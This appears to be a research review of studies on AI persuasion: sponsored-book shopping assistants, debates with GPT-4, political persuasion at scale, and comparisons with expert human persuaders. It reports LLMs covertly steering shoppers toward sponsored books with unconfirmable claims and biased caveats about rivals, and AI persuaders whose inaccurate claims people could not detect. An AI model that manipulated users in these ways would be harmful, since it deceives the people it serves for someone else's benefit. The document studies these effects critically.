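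In the persuasive chat, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 points more often than for other books. They also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (+65 points) and made plausible claims about their reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (+43). Outright false claims were rare (+3). The models gave the other books more caveats and warnings (+55) and more perfunctory descriptions (+42). Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer.

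Criticizing rival books predicted people's choices better than praise did. Compared with equal treatment, giving caveats about every rival but never about the sponsored book was associated with a 20.9-point higher chance that the person chose the sponsored book (95% CI 10.9 to 31.0). The increase was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 11.8 points for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise was not significantly associated with choice.

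These are associations, because the team randomly assigned the instructions but let the models choose their own tactics in each conversation. Suppose someone asks for a novel about beekeeping, and the only good match is the sponsored book. Even an honest assistant would add caveats to the other four, and the person would probably choose the beekeeping novel anyway. Caveats would then be associated with sponsored choices without causing them. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To test the tactics directly, they would have to tell some models to use caveats and others not to.

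Another weakness of the finding about praise is that the models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, leaving few conversations without praise for comparison. Praise may matter a great deal even though this analysis could not detect it. Salvi and colleagues mention the lack of variation but still conclude that the models' power "rests more on diminishing alternatives" than on promoting sponsored books, which is a stronger claim than the data support. When they added measures of writing style, such as length and confidence, to the same analysis, none of the tactics remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

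In the subtle chat, the models used most of these tactics less, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. The team describes this as models selectively holding back, but the models were partly following this condition's instructions to keep all descriptions about the same length.

### Limitations and proposals for regulators

Salvi and colleagues list four limitations. Participants were not spending their own money, the study covered only eBooks, and each person shopped once, whereas repeated use could build either trust or suspicion. The fourth limitation suggests that real effects could be larger: a real advertiser would match products to people instead of promoting them at random. A cheap novel is also about the easiest kind of purchase to influence, so the 61.2% should not be carried over to laptops or pensions. (Horta Ribeiro received a research grant from eBay in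 November 2025 for work on ethical AI shopping. The team states that it used none of the money for this study and that eBay had no role in it.)

The team's main message to regulators is that labels and warnings are necessary but "far from sufficient". They propose three stronger measures: separating the part of a system that recommends products from its commercial goals, having independent auditors examine shopping assistants' instructions and behaviour, and limiting the persuasive techniques the assistants may use.

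The experiment offers some support for the first of the three, though it did not test any of them. The neutral chat was close to a separated system because the model had instructions to ignore which books were sponsored, and people there chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance. Audits would have caught the persuasion in this study, where it was written into the instructions in plain English. It would be harder for them to detect if a developer had trained the model to favour certain products. Limits on technique have the weakest support. Nobody yet knows which techniques cause the effect, and the subtle chat used most of them less, but people there still chose sponsored books about one and a half times as often as in the neutral chat.

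## Salvi's warnings about persuasive AI and the case against them

Salvi gave his main interviews on persuasive AI between May and July 2025, more than a year before the debate study's correction. He argued that AI could already be more persuasive than people, that personal data made it even more so, and that someone could use it on voters at scale almost unnoticed. Later, much larger experiments support the first claim better than his own did, but they weaken the other two.

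### What Salvi has said

On 19 May 2025, the day the journal article came out, Salvi wrote on Bluesky that LLMs "can already reach superhuman persuasiveness", especially with personal information. The next day, Davis (2025) quoted his best-known warning in the *Guardian* article *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, study finds*. Salvi imagined "armies of bots microtargeting undecided voters" with political stories that feel authentic. He called such influence hard to trace, harder to regulate and nearly impossible to debunk in real time, and said he would be surprised if malicious actors had not already started. In remarks to *Nature*, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, he said that people would obviously use LLMs once they saw the advantage, and that he found this "both fascinating and terrifying".

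Salvi spoke at greater length to the news site PsyPost in July 2025. The headline of the article, *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025), quotes him. He also called GPT-4's lead "a landslide", a strong word for an average gap of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. He said GPT-4 had been more persuasive "about 64% of the time", which leaves out the ties, as the publisher's press release had done.

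In the same interview, Salvi said that GPT-4's advantage seemed to come from which arguments it used, not how it presented them. On universal basic income, for instance, it stressed growth and innovation to Republicans and inequality to Democrats. The example shows that the model tailored its arguments, but not that the tailoring changed anyone's mind.

In the same interview, however, he said there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections, which took place in at least 76 countries, and that GPT-4's performance in real online arguments was "still an open question".

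Salvi also saw "enormous potential for good". LLMs had already weakened some people's belief in conspiracy theories, and he thought they might reduce partisan polarization or calm hostile exchanges online. He also wanted to use them to encourage exercise and to move people away from high-emission meat, a problem he had previously addressed through pricing in EPFL's cafeterias. He considered a use good if the persuader's incentives matched the interests of the individual and the public.

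*Corriere della Sera* ran an article on the study under a headline about enormous risks if people misuse AI. In September 2025, Salvi announced a short piece about the study that the Society for Personality and Social Psychology had invited him to write for its blog.

The debate study asks online platforms to take the threat of AI-driven persuasion seriously and do more to counter it. Its one concrete suggestion is to have LLMs write similarly personalized counter-arguments for people who may see deceptive posts.

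Some of the starker language in the coverage came from Salvi's co-authors. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, West spoke of "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", referring to the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. West also stressed that a model could learn far more from social media than from the six survey answers. Gallotti's institute, FBK, emphasized a remedy, its AI4TRUST project, which uses conversations with AI to reduce conspiracy beliefs and has had encouraging early results.

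### Two rival readings

One alternative to Salvi's account is that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information and hardly needs any about its audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their experiments, AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. If the advantage comes from the amount of information, it should hold with nearly any audience, and rules that keep personal data away from persuaders would do little to reduce it.

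The other alternative is that AI is persuasive in conversation but that this may not matter much, because few people will enter a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Researchers pay participants to stay, and the conversations in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes, but an unpaid voter can ignore the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

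If a campaign gets 1% of voters into a conversation and moves each of them 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. A poster that half of all voters see, and that moves each of them by 0.2 points, has the same average effect. The conversation is fifty times as persuasive per person but no more effective overall. On this view, platforms were the right audience for the debate study's advice, because they have some control over who can reach whom.

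These readings don't exclude each other. AI could be a superb persuader because of its volume, and still rarely get a hearing.

### Personalization

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science*, tested personalization on a far larger scale than the debate study. Each of its 76,977 participants talked with one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to persuade them to agree with one of 707 political positions.

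The team personalized the models in three ways. The simplest added the participant's initial attitude, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. Another trained the model further on data that also included nine demographic and political facts about each participant. The third used all this information to train a second model, which then selected persuasive replies.

Personalization helped, but the gains were small compared with those from larger models or extra training. The number of checkable factual claims mattered more. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted these claims in 91,000 conversations, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more claims. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes other research in which highly customized messages did no better than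 a single basic argument.

This evidence contradicts Salvi's claim in interviews that personalization greatly amplifies AI's influence, but it is consistent with his data, because the corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from personalization.

The two studies may also have measured somewhat different things. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so it had to choose an argument, and knowing the listener could plausibly help it choose. A model that can write 300 words at a time can use all the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that making more claims raises the chance that a person sees the ones they are most receptive to. Making more claims would then be a crude substitute for personalization. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by varying both the length limit and the personal data in one experiment.

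Models can also learn about people by talking to them, which is the usual case in practice. One scientist who commented on the debate study for Science Media Centre Spain wanted researchers to examine this. Adapting to the listener may still be useful even if supplying a profile in advance helps only a little, because a model without a profile can also adapt somewhat during the conversation.

The September 2026 correction is the closest Salvi has come to a reply. It brings his published position much nearer to Hackenburg's than the views he gave in interviews, though it doesn't respond to the *Science* study.

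### Skilled human persuaders

The debate study left open whether AI could beat experts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their June 2026 experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The team compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political chat with an AI.

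| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | Best tenth of a 1,154-person tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
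| Coached elite debaters | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. All the expert groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an individual estimate above the AI's average.

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. They could see which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. They made 54% more factual claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not significant.

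The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6) when the team limited its messages to about the length of the debaters' and imposed a delay of about 92 seconds. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the team changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

These results are much stronger evidence than Salvi had for his claim of superhuman persuasiveness, at least in text conversations between strangers. They also undercut his explanation, because the AI systems beat the experts using a prompt that told them to provide information, and lost their lead when they could provide less of it.

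Even so, volume can't explain the debate study's result, because GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents and still persuaded people more when it had their survey answers. A rough comparison within the expert study points the same way. The slowed-down AI did about as well as the coached debaters, at 9.7 points, about 5 points better than the random laypeople. So AI probably doesn't need extra length or speed to beat an ordinary person, though it does seem to need them to beat a champion.

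The evidence that factual claims are what make AI persuasive is good but incomplete. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but this is a correlation between group averages, and groups that make more claims may also differ in other ways. *Just the Facts* (2026), a November study of conversations about conspiracy theories, also found that facts mattered, but halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the effect. A few well-chosen facts may be enough against a specific conspiracy theory, because the believer has said exactly what needs answering.

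Information may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. For a final test, on donations, they therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what each donation would achieve. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

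For anyone who shares Salvi's concern about propaganda, the most worrying result is that people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Salvi said that AI influence would be nearly impossible to debunk in real time, and the people in these conversations were not debunking it themselves.

### Effects outside the laboratory

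Salvi's warning to *The Guardian* was about covert bots working on voters over time, which is a different situation from a single paid conversation. A field experiment in November 2026 put numbers on the difference. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. (The standard deviation measures how widely attitudes vary. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the two shifts would be 0.85 and 9 points.)

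This narrows Salvi's claim considerably. The covert campaign he feared had a small effect, and the large effect came from conversations that people can decline. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations could still matter in a very close election if a campaign achieved it across the whole electorate, but the sceptics think reaching the whole electorate is hard. The averages alone don't show whether most people ignored the persuasion or noticed it and were unmoved.

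The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary from December 2025, describes election experiments in which about a third of the effect lasted a month. A campaign could time its conversations for the last week before a vote, so fading is less reassuring about elections than about lasting changes in public opinion.

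Those election experiments also complicate Salvi's view that undecided voters are the natural targets. Chatbots were better at persuading people who had opposed a candidate than at mobilizing existing supporters. In the expert study, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Salvi was probably right that people would start using these tools. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that, by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. The reports don't establish that this changed any votes.

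His description of such persuasion as "almost invisible" needs qualification. Most participants in his own debates recognised GPT-4 as an AI, and suspecting an AI did not make them more resistant. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the shopping study, people mostly missed that the assistant was promoting particular books. Telling users only that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them, because they may still not recognise its purpose.
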